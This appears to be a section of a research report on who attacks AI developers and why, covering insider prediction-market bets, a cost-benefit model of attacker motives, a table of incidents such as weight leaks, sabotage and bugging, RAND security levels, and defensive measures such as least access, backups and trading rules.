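Unusual Whales, which sells market data, had flagged 77 positions in 60 Polymarket accounts as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023. It considered each account's age, its trading history and the size of the bet. Two days after OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, one new account bet that he would return. It made more than $16,000 and never bet again. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 accounts with no history bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome.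 The Information reported that four accounts together made over $13,000 in December 2025 by betting correctly that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th.

These figures don't show how many employees were dishonest. One person can control several accounts, and an outsider can guess a release date from public hints. The $309,486 is the amount staked, not the profit. New accounts that bet heavily and lose probably attract less attention than those that win. The 13 accounts are the hardest to explain as luck, because they appeared so close together and averaged nearly $24,000 each. But an employee's friends could have placed those bets as easily as the employee.

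Some people defend the practice. Shayne Coplan, Polymarket's chief executive, once praised the market for creating a "financial incentive to divulge information", according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. Informed bets make the odds more accurate, but they also take money from bettors who don't know the secret, and they can reveal a developer's plans to competitors who watch the odds. Polymarket's rules now bar users from trading where they might have confidential information or could influence the outcome, Grantham-Philips (2026) reported.

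The ban on influencing outcomes matters for sabotage. An engineer who holds contracts that pay if a model is not released this month has a reason to delay it, and a small fault might be enough. No public case of this kind seems to exist at an AI developer, and the size of the markets limits the temptation. Polymarket's October 2026 market on which company had the best AI model had a volume of about $4.2 million, according to DeFi Rate (2026). Volume counts the same money each time it changes hands, so the winnings available were smaller. A highly paid engineer would hardly be tempted by a thousand dollars' worth of contracts, but he might be if he also had a grievance.

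Prosecutors have started to bring cases, but none had produced a reported verdict by early December. The most relevant case is against Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer in Switzerland. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* alleges that he used an internal Google tool to bet about $2.75 million on Polymarket in late 2025 and made about $1.2 million. One winning bet was about the year's most-searched person. The charges, announced in May 2026, are commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering.

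Spagnuolo asked the court in September to dismiss the charges. According to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), his lawyers argue that the bets were not swaps, the type of financial contract the commodities law covers, and that American law does not reach a foreigner betting on a foreign platform. They also argue that the information had no commercial value to Google. That argument would be harder to make about the release date of a frontier model, which competitors would like to know.

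The first court ruling on whether such bets are swaps may come in the case of Gannon Van Dyke, a former special forces soldier. He allegedly bet about $34,000 on the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, while helping to plan the operation, and made more than $400,000. At a hearing in October, the judge seemed unconvinced by the defence's claim that this was just gambling, and said "the core criminality" was the use of secret information (Fisher, 2026, *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*). The trial was due to open on December 7, with the swaps question still undecided (Tupikova, 2026, *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*). An employee of the accounting firm KPMG also reportedly faces charges over bets on companies it audits (Tupikova, 2026, *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets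 on Audit Clients*).

New rules are still only proposals. In June 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets in the United States, proposed limits on the events they may cover (*Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations*, 2026). A second proposal would make regulated exchanges record each customer's employer and occupation, according to DeFi Rate's *CFTC Proposes Employer, Occupation Reporting Requirement for Prediction Market Traders*. Those records would make it easier to notice a cluster of bets by one developer's staff. The requirement would not apply to Polymarket's main market, which operates offshore and is where Spagnuolo allegedly traded. Few of the more than 100 organisations that Semafor contacted in March had explicit rules of their own on prediction markets.

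### Did DeepSeek's owner bet against Nvidia?

DeepSeek's new model set off a plunge in Nvidia's shares on January 27, 2025, and some investors wondered whether DeepSeek's owner had profited. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also runs High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses AI to make investment decisions (Ma, 2025, *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek*). The American investor Bill Ackman asked publicly whether the fund had made a fortune with short-dated put options on Nvidia.

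Liang had an opportunity. He knew how good the model was, when it would come out, and how to trade. But no public trading record shows that he or High-Flyer made the bet, and no regulator has announced a case.

The timing counts against it too. DeepSeek released the model on January 20, and Nvidia's shares ended that week higher. Put options that expired on Friday, January 24, would have expired one trading day before the fall. Someone who expected the release to cause a crash would have had to predict a delay that surprised most of Wall Street, or buy longer-dated options and wait. High-Flyer was also known mainly for trading Chinese shares, and Chinese rules restrict how much money funds can move abroad, although a fund manager might have had accounts elsewhere.

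Even if Liang did bet, he would not have done what Duronio or Klyushin did. He would have traded on his own company's information, which is generally lawful in the United States unless the trader breaches a duty to someone else. The model was also good, and a competitor can profit from a rival's fall by building something better. Liang may have bet, but the suggestion rests entirely on his having had the opportunity, as did anyone else at DeepSeek who knew the release date.

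## A model of motives and an estimate for AI developers

Most people who could profit from a secret or an attack never try to. In *Crime and Punishment*, the economist Becker (1974) proposed that a person commits an offence if he expects to get more out of it than out of any other use of his time and resources. On this view, criminals want much the same things as other people but face different gains and losses.

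Becker counted the income from a crime as "monetary plus psychic", so an attacker's income can include both the satisfaction of ruining a former manager's project and the money from selling stolen files.

### The attacker's choice

For attacks on AI developers, it helps to split that income by motive. A person attacks if

*p*(*G* + *M* + *V*) − *qS* − *C* > 0.

- *p* is the chance that the attack succeeds.
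- *G* is the direct gain, such as a ransom or the price of stolen files.
- *M* is market or competitive profit, such as the winnings from a bet or the customers a rival gains.
- *V* is the value the attacker places on revenge, a cause or status. It equals the smallest payment that would persuade him to give that satisfaction up.
- *q* is the chance of getting caught.
- *S* is the penalty, including prison, lost pay and disgrace, expressed in money.
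- *C* is the cost of the attack, including time, tools, the stake in any bet and the attacker's own reluctance to do wrong.

These are all the attacker's estimates, and he may be badly mistaken about them.

Becker's own formula for the expected benefit is *cU*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *c*)*U*(*Y*). Here *c* is the chance of conviction, *Y* is the income from the crime, *f* is the punishment expressed in money, and *U* converts money into satisfaction. If satisfaction rises in proportion to money, this simplifies to *Y* − *cf*. The version above splits *Y* into three parts, allows for failure and subtracts the cost.

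Suppose an engineer can sell an unpublished training method for $400,000. He gives himself a 60% chance of success and a 30% chance of getting caught, which would cost him $500,000. His effort and reluctance come to $20,000. The sum is

0.6 × $400,000 − 0.3 × $500,000 − $20,000 = $70,000,

so he steals the method.

A colleague the company has dismissed wants to wreck a training run. He would make no money from it, but he would have to be paid $400,000 to give up his revenge. His chances and costs are the same as the thief's, except that he is too angry to think much about prison, so he treats the penalty as if it were $100,000. That is probably realistic, since Keeney and colleagues judged that most of the saboteurs they studied had not considered how severe the consequences might be. His sum comes to $190,000.

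| Change in defences | Thief | Avenger |
|---|---|---|
| None | +$70,000 | +$190,000 |
| The chance of getting caught, or the penalty, doubles | −$80,000 | +$160,000 |
| The chance of success falls to 30% | −$50,000 | +$70,000 |
| The chance of success falls to 10% | −$130,000 | −$10,000 |
| The stolen method loses half its sale value | −$50,000 | +$190,000 |
| A fair settlement reduces the wish for revenge to $50,000 | +$70,000 | −$20,000 |

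A negative figure means the person does not attack. Rearranging the formula gives the minimum chance of success that makes an attack worthwhile, (*qS* + *C*)/(*G* + *M* + *V*), which is 42.5% for the thief and 12.5% for the avenger. Moderately good access controls would therefore deter the thief, but only very good ones would deter the avenger.

With other numbers, the avenger could be the easier of the two to stop, but some conclusions do not depend on the numbers. Making stolen files harder to sell can deter only someone who meant to sell them, and a fair settlement can deter only someone with a grievance. Reducing the chance of success works on both attackers, because *p* multiplies every kind of benefit.

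Becker also pointed out that the same prison sentence costs more to people who could earn more outside. An engineer on $1 million a year who spends two years in prison loses $2 million in pay alone. With that penalty, the thief's sum falls to −$380,000. This may be one reason why well-paid AI engineers in the known thefts seem to have stolen for a new job or a company of their own, not for a quick sale.

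Doubling *q* has the same effect in the table as doubling *S*, because the formula multiplies them. Judges commonly believe that certain detection deters better than severe punishment. Becker showed that if offenders weigh risks as he assumed, this belief implies that they like risk. A 10% chance of losing $1 million and a 20% chance of losing $500,000 have the same average loss, but someone who likes risk prefers the first. A simpler explanation is that the tenth year in prison matters less to people than the first. In either case, better detection probably deters more than longer sentences, and a company has much more control over detection.

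### Where the model fails

Some attackers don't weigh the consequences. An engineer who deletes a directory ten minutes after an argument has not estimated his chance of getting caught, so the access he has during those ten minutes matters far more than the penalty.

Other attackers expect to be caught and may even want to be. Suppose a man counts prison as a $200,000 loss but the audience at his trial as a $300,000 gain. *S* is then −$100,000, so better detection makes the attack more attractive to him.

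The formula also uses one chance of success for every payoff, although an attack can succeed in one way and fail in another. Roger Duronio's logic bomb damaged UBS as he intended, but his options expired worthless. The formula compares attacking with doing nothing, whereas Becker compared it with the next best alternative. An extortionist who finds one developer too well defended will try another, while someone who hates his old employer probably won't.

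The formula's biggest weakness is *V*. Nobody can measure it before an attack, and afterward anyone can choose a value large enough to explain what happened. The formula therefore can't predict who will attack. It is more useful for asking which term a security measure changes, and whether that term matters to a particular kind of attacker.

### Defending against an unknown type of attacker

A security team seldom knows whether its next attacker will be a thief or someone seeking revenge. Security games are one way to plan for this. In these models, the defender chooses how often to protect each target. Attackers observe those frequencies but not which targets are protected on a given day, and each type of attacker then picks the target that suits him best. Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using such a model in 2007 to schedule checkpoints and dog patrols.

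Suppose a developer can audit either its stored model weights or its training cluster each night, but not both. Auditing the weights on 40% of nights would deter a thief, but deterring a saboteur would require auditing the cluster on 80% of nights, so the developer cannot deter both. A theft would cost $50 million and sabotage $10 million, unless the developer audited the target that night.

Let *t* be the chance that the next would-be attacker is a thief. If the developer deters thieves, it can audit the cluster on the other 60% of nights, and its expected loss is (1 − *t*) × 0.4 × $10 million. If it deters saboteurs, its expected loss is *t* × 0.8 × $50 million. Deterring thieves is better whenever *t* is above 1/11, or about 9%. The best schedule is the same whether thieves make up 30% or 80% of attackers, so the developer doesn't need to know which is true.

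Security games usually assume that the defender knows what each type of attacker wants and that attackers choose well. Adversarial risk analysis, which David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks proposed in 2009, relaxes both assumptions. The defender writes down a range for each quantity in the attacker's decision, draws values from those ranges thousands of times, and counts how often an attack looks worthwhile to the attacker.

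For example, suppose the avenger's *V* is equally likely to be anything between zero and $400,000. With the other figures unchanged, he attacks in 79% of cases. Halving his chance of success reduces this to 58%. The same measure seemed useless against him in the earlier table because those calculations treated the defender as knowing exactly how angry he was.

### Which incidents to count

Both methods need some idea of how common each type of attacker is. For AI developers, the only direct evidence is a short list of known incidents. An incident qualifies for the list below if it meets all these conditions:

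- The target is a company that trains large AI models, or someone who works for one.
- The act is a serious incident. Attempts count and mere threats do not. Publishing or using a restricted model without permission counts as theft of core technology.
- At least part of it happened between January 2023 and early December 2026.
- A court, a prosecutor, the company or an established news organisation has described it.
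- A person decided to do it, which rules out the break-in by OpenAI's agents.

A campaign counts once, however many people or companies took part. If stolen material is valuable mainly because a competitor can use it, the main motive is rivalry, and the thief's own pay is a second motive. If the evidence does not favour any motive, the main motive is unknown.

Several incidents do not fit the familiar accounts of thieves, avengers and activists. Early in 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their latest technology and took details of the technology's design. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. According to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), executives told staff that April but did not tell the public or the FBI. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no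 ties to a foreign government. Even if they were right, the hacker could still have wanted money, status or an advantage for another company.

There is more evidence about the recorder OpenAI found in September 2026, but the motive is still unclear. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found it hidden in toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room. Prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer who had no authority to attend meetings there, with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. According to Constantin's *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (2026), no plea had been reported by October 14. OpenAI says nobody took model weights, source code or customer data.

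Prosecutors say that a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit Alfozan to a new AI venture, and that he said he would not leave OpenAI until his shares vested. They also say a Saudi military official paid for Alfozan's wife and son to leave the country after his arrest. But they have not said why he wanted the recordings, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026). His lawyers say the family booked its original flights more than two weeks before the alleged installation, to spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia, and that he was about to become an American citizen. If he is guilty, rivalry is the most likely motive. Officials' description of the case as a national security matter is not evidence of his motive.

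Curiosity seems a better explanation for the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had restricted to selected partners because of its hacking ability. A handful of people in a private online forum got access on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). One of them was an Anthropic contractor or worked for one. They guessed where to find the model partly from information that other hackers had stolen from Mercor, a start-up that supplies training data, Fortune (2026) reported. They used Mythos for harmless tasks, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. They could probably have sold the access, so their restraint is some evidence that they wanted the thrill or status of having it.

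People have also published models without permission. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA on a public forum, though Meta had shared them only with approved researchers. In January 2024, a Mistral model appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer. Neither leak brought any obvious profit. The LLaMA leaker may have believed that models should be free to all, but nobody has established who it was.

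Attackers have also disrupted AI services. In November 2023, a group calling itself Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility for flooding ChatGPT with traffic and cited OpenAI's alleged support for Israel as a reason. American prosecutors later charged two brothers with running the group, which also sold its attack tools. In January 2025, DeepSeek limited new registrations and blamed large-scale malicious attacks, whose motive is unknown.

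Only one incident on the list was clearly motivated by direct gain. In May 2026, a group called TeamPCP offered to sell what it said were 450 of Mistral's internal code repositories for about $25,000. It invited Mistral to buy them and threatened to publish everything within a week if nobody did, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. Mistral confirmed that the group had got into a code management system but said the affected data were not part of its core code. The low price suggests that the files were not very valuable, or that thieves have trouble selling such material.

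| Date | Incident | Main motive | Second motive | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | Linwei Ding's theft from Google | Rivalry | Direct gain | Convicted of theft; appeal pending |
| Early 2023 | Intrusion into OpenAI's staff forum | Unknown | None known | Reported; attacker not named |
| March 2023 | Publication of LLaMA's weights | Unknown | Perhaps ideology | Leak known; leaker not identified |
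| November 2023 | Attack on ChatGPT's service | Ideology | Direct gain | Claimed by a group |
| January 2024 | Publication of a Mistral model | Status or curiosity | None known | Company's account |
| 2024 | Sabotage of training at ByteDance | Grievance | Rivalry | Partly admitted; civil appeal pending |
| January 2025 | Attack on DeepSeek's service | Unknown | None known | Company's account |
| 2025 | Copying of xAI's source code | Rivalry | Direct gain | Alleged |
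| Disclosed 2026 | Distillation of Claude | Rivalry | None known | Alleged |
| Reported February 2026 | Prediction-market bets by an OpenAI employee | Market profit | None known | Employee fired; no known charge |
| April 2026 | Firebombing of Sam Altman's home | Ideology | Status | Alleged; not guilty plea |
| April 2026 | Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos | Status or curiosity | None known | Reported |
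| May 2026 | Theft of code from Mistral | Direct gain | Status | Intrusion confirmed; extent uncertain |
| September 2026 | Recorder in OpenAI's conference room | Unknown | Perhaps rivalry | Alleged |

Only Ding's case has led to a criminal conviction, so a list of proved cases would be too short for estimating any motive's share.

The list leaves out some close cases. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data from Mercor, according to Fortune (2026), but Mercor is a supplier and does not train frontier models. OpenAI said malware had infected two employees' devices and taken a limited set of credentials. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* attributes this to TeamPCP's May campaign, which the list already counts.

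OpenAI has also accused a former employee of sending more than 100 files about an unreleased device to personal accounts and pitching the device to Apple (Stanciuc, *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple*, 2026). Apple says its review found no evidence of this (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Claims Ex-Employee Sent 100+ Secret Device Files to Personal Accounts*, 2026). In another case, US prosecutors charged two former Google engineers and one engineer's husband with stealing secrets about a phone processor (Bloomberg, *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets*, 2026). Neither a consumer device nor a phone chip is core technology for training models. Michele Spagnuolo's alleged bets used Google's search data, which have little to do with its AI models.

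### The share by count

Nine of the 14 incidents, or 64%, had a known main motive other than direct gain. With so few cases, the margin of error matters more than the percentage. The usual formula for a margin of error works badly in small samples and can even give shares above 100%. The Wilson interval avoids this. If *x* is the observed share of *n* incidents, it runs between

[*x* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*x*(1 − *x*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

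where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Main motive | Incidents | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | 3 | 21% | 8–48% |
| Ideology | 2 | 14% | 4–40% |
| Status or curiosity | 2 | 14% | 4–40% |
| Grievance | 1 | 7% | 1–31% |
| Market profit | 1 | 7% | 1–31% |
| Direct gain | 1 | 7% | 1–31% |
| Unknown | 4 | 29% | 12–55% |
| Any known motive except direct gain | 9 | 64% | 39–84% |

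These intervals are still too narrow because they assume that the incidents are independent and that each had the same chance of becoming public. One attack can lead to another, as when the Mythos group used information from the Mercor theft. The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI became public only because two people told a reporter more than a year later. Secret payments to extortionists would make direct gain look rarer than it is, and unnoticed copying by foreign states would do the same for rivalry.

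### How the share moves

Much depends on cases with mixed or unknown motives.

| Choice | Incidents with another main motive | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Treat all unknown motives as direct gain | 9 of 14 | 64% |
| Leave out the unknown motives | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Treat no unknown motive as direct gain | 13 of 14 | 93% |
| Also make direct gain the main motive wherever it is now second | 6 of 14 | 43% |
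| Do that and treat the prediction-market bets as direct gain | 5 of 14 | 36% |
| Count the three companies accused of distillation separately | 11 of 16 | 69% |
| Add the five near misses | 11 of 19 | 58% |

The last four rows treat unknown motives as direct gain. The fourth row makes this change for Ding, the xAI engineers and the attack on ChatGPT, which seems reasonable at least for Ding. In the last row, the thefts at Mercor and OpenAI count as direct gain and the phone-processor case as unknown.

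*General breach data* point towards a much lower share, since at most 12% of the breaches in Verizon's data had no financial motive. Someone who trusted those data might count them as *w* extra incidents and add them to the ten whose motive is known. The share would then be (9 + 0.12*w*)/(10 + *w*), which is 51% if *w* is 10, 25% if *w* is 50 and 19% if *w* is 100.

*w* should probably be small. Verizon found ransomware in 48% of breaches, and ransomware groups attack many kinds of businesses that have no valuable technology. Verizon's data also include many thefts of passwords and customer records, which the definition of a serious incident leaves out. That exclusion inflates the share of other motives, much as the exclusion of theft and fraud did in the 2005 sabotage study. The 64% applies only to serious incidents, which are rare, and most of the criminals who try to break into an AI developer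 on an ordinary day are probably after money.

*Weighting by harm* could change the answer completely. Theft of algorithmic insights could erase a lead that took years and billions of dollars to build, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. If one of the 14 incidents cost its victim $1 billion and the others averaged $5 million, the largest would account for 94% of the total harm. Rivalry would then account for nearly all the damage if that incident was the distillation of Claude, but the motive for nearly all of it would be unknown if it was the intrusion into OpenAI's forum. Nobody has published losses for most of these incidents, so any share weighted by harm would depend mostly on a guess about the losses from one incident.

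Across all reasonable ways of counting, about a third to nine tenths of serious incidents at AI developers have a motive other than direct gain. The share is probably more than half, but the evidence allows little more precision than that. The estimate would fall below a third only if an analyst gave general breach data several times as much weight as the AI cases.

Quoting the 64% on its own, or a share for any single motive, would be false precision. Three incidents motivated by rivalry and one by grievance do not show that rivalry is more common. If the two motives were equally common, four incidents would split at least that unevenly 63% of the time.

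## Which security measures depend on the attacker's motive

A head of security might object that motive makes no difference to a defence, because a measure that stops a spy also stops a vengeful engineer. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the best-known security framework for AI developers, takes roughly this view. It ranks attackers by what they can do, and each of its five categories includes all the abilities of the weaker ones. A developer that can stop the most capable attackers should therefore be able to stop everyone else, whatever their motive.

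RAND defines each category by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each category has a matching security level, which lists the measures that should defeat such an operation.

| Level | Attackers | People and time | Budget | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | $1,000 | Multifactor login; access logs; backup tools |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers; outside security tests |
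| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months | $1 million | Two-person approval; limits on copying; an insider-threat programme |
| 4 | Leading state hackers on standard operations | 100 people, a year | $10 million | Isolated storage; hardware limits on outgoing data |
| 5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | Isolated networks; government-cleared staff |

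The levels are cumulative. Insiders are in the third category despite far smaller budgets, because they start with access. The examples for level 5 come from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who extended the framework to algorithmic insights. Even a level 5 system is described only as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. The scheme rests on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 experts, who agreed much less about the strongest attackers than about the weaker ones.

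### What a ranking by capability leaves out

The objection is mostly right about the theft of model weights, because a thief who can't reach the weights fails whether he wants money, fame or a job at a competitor.

But the framework covers only theft. It leaves out integrity (whether anyone has altered a system) and availability (whether it still works). Its feasibility scores also assume an attacker who will accept the costs and risks of stealing weights. The framework therefore assumes a single motive and doesn't cover someone who wants to ruin a training run, frighten a researcher or push down a share price. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* does mention altered weights, which can degrade a model or help an attacker target its users.

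Ranking attackers by capability also puts some dangerous people at the bottom. The attack on Sam Altman's home took a bottle, some fuel and a trip from Texas, which together probably cost less than the $1,000 budget RAND assumes for an amateur. In the 2026 benchmarks, the closest measure to protecting staff at home is on-site living quarters, which appear only at level 5.

RAND's third category groups disgruntled employees with crime syndicates because stopping either costs about the same. RAND acknowledges that the measures against them overlap only partly, and its security level 3 includes both sets. A company that can afford only half of those measures has to decide which kind of attacker worries it more.

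Motive also affects the warning signs and how well punishment deters. A resentful administrator may quarrel with colleagues for months, but managers won't see such behavior from a rival's engineer who queries their company's model through false accounts. The threat of prison may deter a thief but not someone who expects humanity to die out soon.

Most companies can't yet realistically stop the most capable attackers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security levels 4 and 5 to change how a company works and perhaps to require government help. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal for a national effort to reach the top level, predicts that AI models will increasingly empower attackers with few resources. If amateurs can get professional skills this way, their motives become a better guide to what they will do.

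### Measures that work against any motive

Lowering an attacker's chance of success reduces every payoff he might hope for, including revenge. Measures that do this should come first because they don't require the company to guess who will attack.

*Least access* means giving people only the access their work requires. At level 3, RAND would let at most 20 people copy the weights. Approved researchers could run their own code on the weights but take out only a limited amount of data, such as one gigabyte a month each for up to 50 accounts. At that rate, one researcher would need 1,000 months to copy a one-terabyte model, but 50 working together would need 20, so the cap on accounts matters as much as the monthly limit. RAND advises assuming that a thief could make do with a tenth of the data or less, which would cut the time for the 50 to two months or less.

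The effectiveness of limits on outbound data depends on what the attacker does, whatever the motive. The limits work equally well against a spy, a thief who wants to sell the model and an idealist who wants to publish it. They do nothing against sabotage, since a command to delete a file sends almost no data out.

Requiring a second person to approve code changes covers some of that gap. RAND requires this for sensitive code, mainly code that can reach or protect the weights, and warns against any way to bypass it. Extending the rule to training code would force a saboteur to deceive or recruit a colleague, though reviewers can miss a well-hidden fault. A 2008 study by Moore and colleagues found that saboteurs had exploited the ability to release code without anyone checking it. Because researchers change experimental code many times a day, a sensible compromise would be to require approval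 only for code that runs on large shared jobs.

*Logs* help investigators whatever the attacker's motive, as long as the attacker can't edit them. But they deter only attackers who care about getting caught. At level 2, RAND recommends recording sensitive actions in a system that accepts new entries but no changes. At ByteDance, login records narrowed the suspects to two people, according to the former colleagues who accuse Tian Keyu.

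*Backups* limit the damage from deletion. Suppose a training run uses 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each, or $480,000 a day, and a saboteur wipes it on day 30. If he can also delete the saved copies, the company loses $14.4 million of computing. If it keeps a daily copy out of his reach, it loses at most $480,000. But if he instead corrupts the training data on day 20 and nobody notices until day 30, the last ten daily copies are useless and the company loses $4.8 million.

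*Integrity checks* shorten that delay. RAND recommends keeping a trusted, read-only copy of important software and frequently comparing it with what is running. A developer could do the same with training code and data, and could repeat a sample of training steps on separate machines, although small rounding differences make exact comparison difficult. By the colleagues' account, the altered code at ByteDance took about three months to find. An automatic nightly comparison might have found it in a day, but would not have caught malicious code that a careless reviewer had already approved.

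*Physical searches* are also useful whatever the attacker's motive. Level 3 includes a thorough sweep for unauthorised devices about once a month. Staff were able to remove the recorder they found in OpenAI's conference room in September, even though nobody has yet established why it was there.

The evidence for all of these measures comes from cases where they were missing. The seventh edition of the *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) recommends least access, change controls, monitoring and secure backups on the basis of more than 3,000 insider incidents. In each, a court convicted the insider or found them liable. These cases show how attacks succeed, but not how many attacks good controls prevent, because prevented attacks don't lead to court cases. There seems to be no controlled comparison of these measures for training runs. The case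 for them rests on how they work, and it is strong for backups and least access and somewhat weaker for code review.

### Measures that depend on the motive

*Removing access before announcing a dismissal* is aimed at attacks motivated by grievance, and it has the best evidence of any measure in this group. Most of the saboteurs in the 2005 study were former staff. Moore and colleagues report that 57% of the saboteurs had no authorised access when they attacked and 64% used remote access. Some had prepared hidden accounts, so besides closing the person's own account, the company has to change shared passwords and look for accounts that nobody can explain.

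Cutting off someone's access can itself cause harm, as when disabling Davis Lu's account set off the program that locked out his colleagues. Before cutting off someone with deep access to its systems, a company should look for programs that run under that person's name or that check whether the account still exists. Losing access before being told why is also humiliating, so a manager should explain the reason in person within minutes.

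Revoking employees' access when they leave does little against rivalry, because an employee who plans to take files to a competitor can copy them before he resigns. Linwei Ding copied Google's files while he still worked there. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose that departing staff return company data or confirm that they have deleted it, which relies on the staff's honesty. The experts they consulted rated the risk from former employees as high for attackers at every level, including amateurs.

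*Fair handling of disputes* could prevent some grievances from forming, but it would not influence a foreign intelligence service or an outsider who holds put options. Most of the evidence for it comes from Carnegie Mellon's surveys and simulations, which are suggestive but weak.

*Protected reporting channels* are for people who act from conscience. An engineer who thinks managers have hidden a dangerous test result is less likely to leak it if a regulator or the board will listen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection at level 2, alongside ordinary measures such as disk encryption. No study seems to have tested whether such channels reduce leaks from AI developers, but they are worth having because some of the reports will be correct.

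*Trading rules* address indirect profit. Many listed companies already forbid staff to short the company's shares or trade options on them. An AI developer's rules should also cover suppliers, partners and competitors, whose share prices can change on news about the developer. In 2024 a California jury found a drug company's employee liable for insider trading after he used news about his employer to buy options in a similar company. The rules should also cover prediction markets and forbid bets on events that an employee can influence, such as a release date. There is no good evidence on how many people such rules deter, and they are hard to enforce when someone can bet through a friend's account. They would not bind an outsider such as Sergei W., the Dortmund bomber.

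*Prepared answers to false rumours* matter most against a trader whose stock options expire within days. An activist or a rival may be satisfied with suspicion that lingers for a year. Besides arranging for an outside investigator, a developer could decide in advance who will speak for it and how to reach the stock exchange at any hour. The quick recovery of Emulex's shares suggests that speed helps, but that is only one case.

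*Protection at home* is for attacks motivated by ideology or personal grievance. Guards stopped the man at OpenAI's headquarters, but only after the alleged attack on Altman's home. Full-time guards for everyone on the man's list of names and addresses would be extremely expensive. Removing home addresses from commercial databases, fitting alarms and giving staff a number to call about threats would be much cheaper. There is no evidence on how well these measures work for AI researchers, and there have been too few attacks to produce much.

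### What AI developers say they do

Developers' published policies mostly describe attackers by capability, as RAND does. When Anthropic activated stricter safeguards for a new model in May 2025, it reported more than 100 security controls. These included requiring two people to approve access to model weights, controlling changes to systems more closely, and limiting how fast data could leave the network. That month it also amended its Responsible Scaling Policy so that this standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, meaning staff who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. The change was candid, since such insiders are hard to stop, but it also excluded many of the people with the best opportunity to attack.

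The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends roughly RAND security level 2 for models that could help someone make biological weapons and level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. But level 2 doesn't try to stop insiders at all, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Google has already lost secrets to an insider, so its actual defences probably go beyond level 2.

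xAI wrote in August 2025 that its security was sufficient to keep "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical model information. About a week later it sued Xuechen Li, accusing him of taking exactly that kind of information. If the accusation is true, the statement was wrong when xAI published it.

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened access to its work by keeping some technology on offline computers, using fingerprint scans at some doors, blocking internet connections by default and restricting who could discuss sensitive projects. The company's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets any employee report suspected breaches through a policy on raising concerns. In the prediction-market case, OpenAI treated betting on confidential information as a firing offence.

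Rules in the European Union and California now push developers to consider insider threats. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to state which attackers their security should stop and to include insiders among them. California's frontier AI law requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer or modification by outsiders or staff. "Modification" covers some kinds of sabotage. The law also requires an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic risk, with monthly updates to the person who made the report.

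Developers have published much less about the other measures that depend on motive. Meta discloses its spending on Mark Zuckerberg's security, which has exceeded $20 million a year, but companies rarely describe how they protect ordinary researchers. Secrecy about physical protection is reasonable, since a published plan for guarding someone's house helps the attacker. Companies have less reason to keep quiet about their trading rules or how they handle disputes.

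All of these are the companies' own statements, and most date from 2025. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" measures like those at the lower levels, which is an informed guess rather than an audit finding.

### Two saboteurs among 5,000 staff

Suppose an AI developer tries to identify dangerous employees because this seems more efficient than restricting everyone. It has 5,000 staff, two of whom will eventually commit sabotage. It buys a screening system that scores messages, working hours and personnel records. The system flags 80% of future saboteurs and 5% of everyone else, which would be impressive for a prediction about human behaviour.

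On average the system correctly flags 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 people. It also wrongly flags 0.05 × 4,998, or about 250. The chance that a flagged person is a saboteur is therefore

1.6 / (1.6 + 249.9) = 0.64%,

or about one in 157. There is also a 36% chance that the system misses at least one of the two.

Two is a plausible number. *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (Moore, Perl and colleagues, 2016) simulated a company of about 1,000 people that suffered roughly six insider attacks in 20 years. At that rate, a company of 5,000 would suffer about 1.5 a year. However, Moore and colleagues chose the rate because it seemed reasonable and did not measure it.

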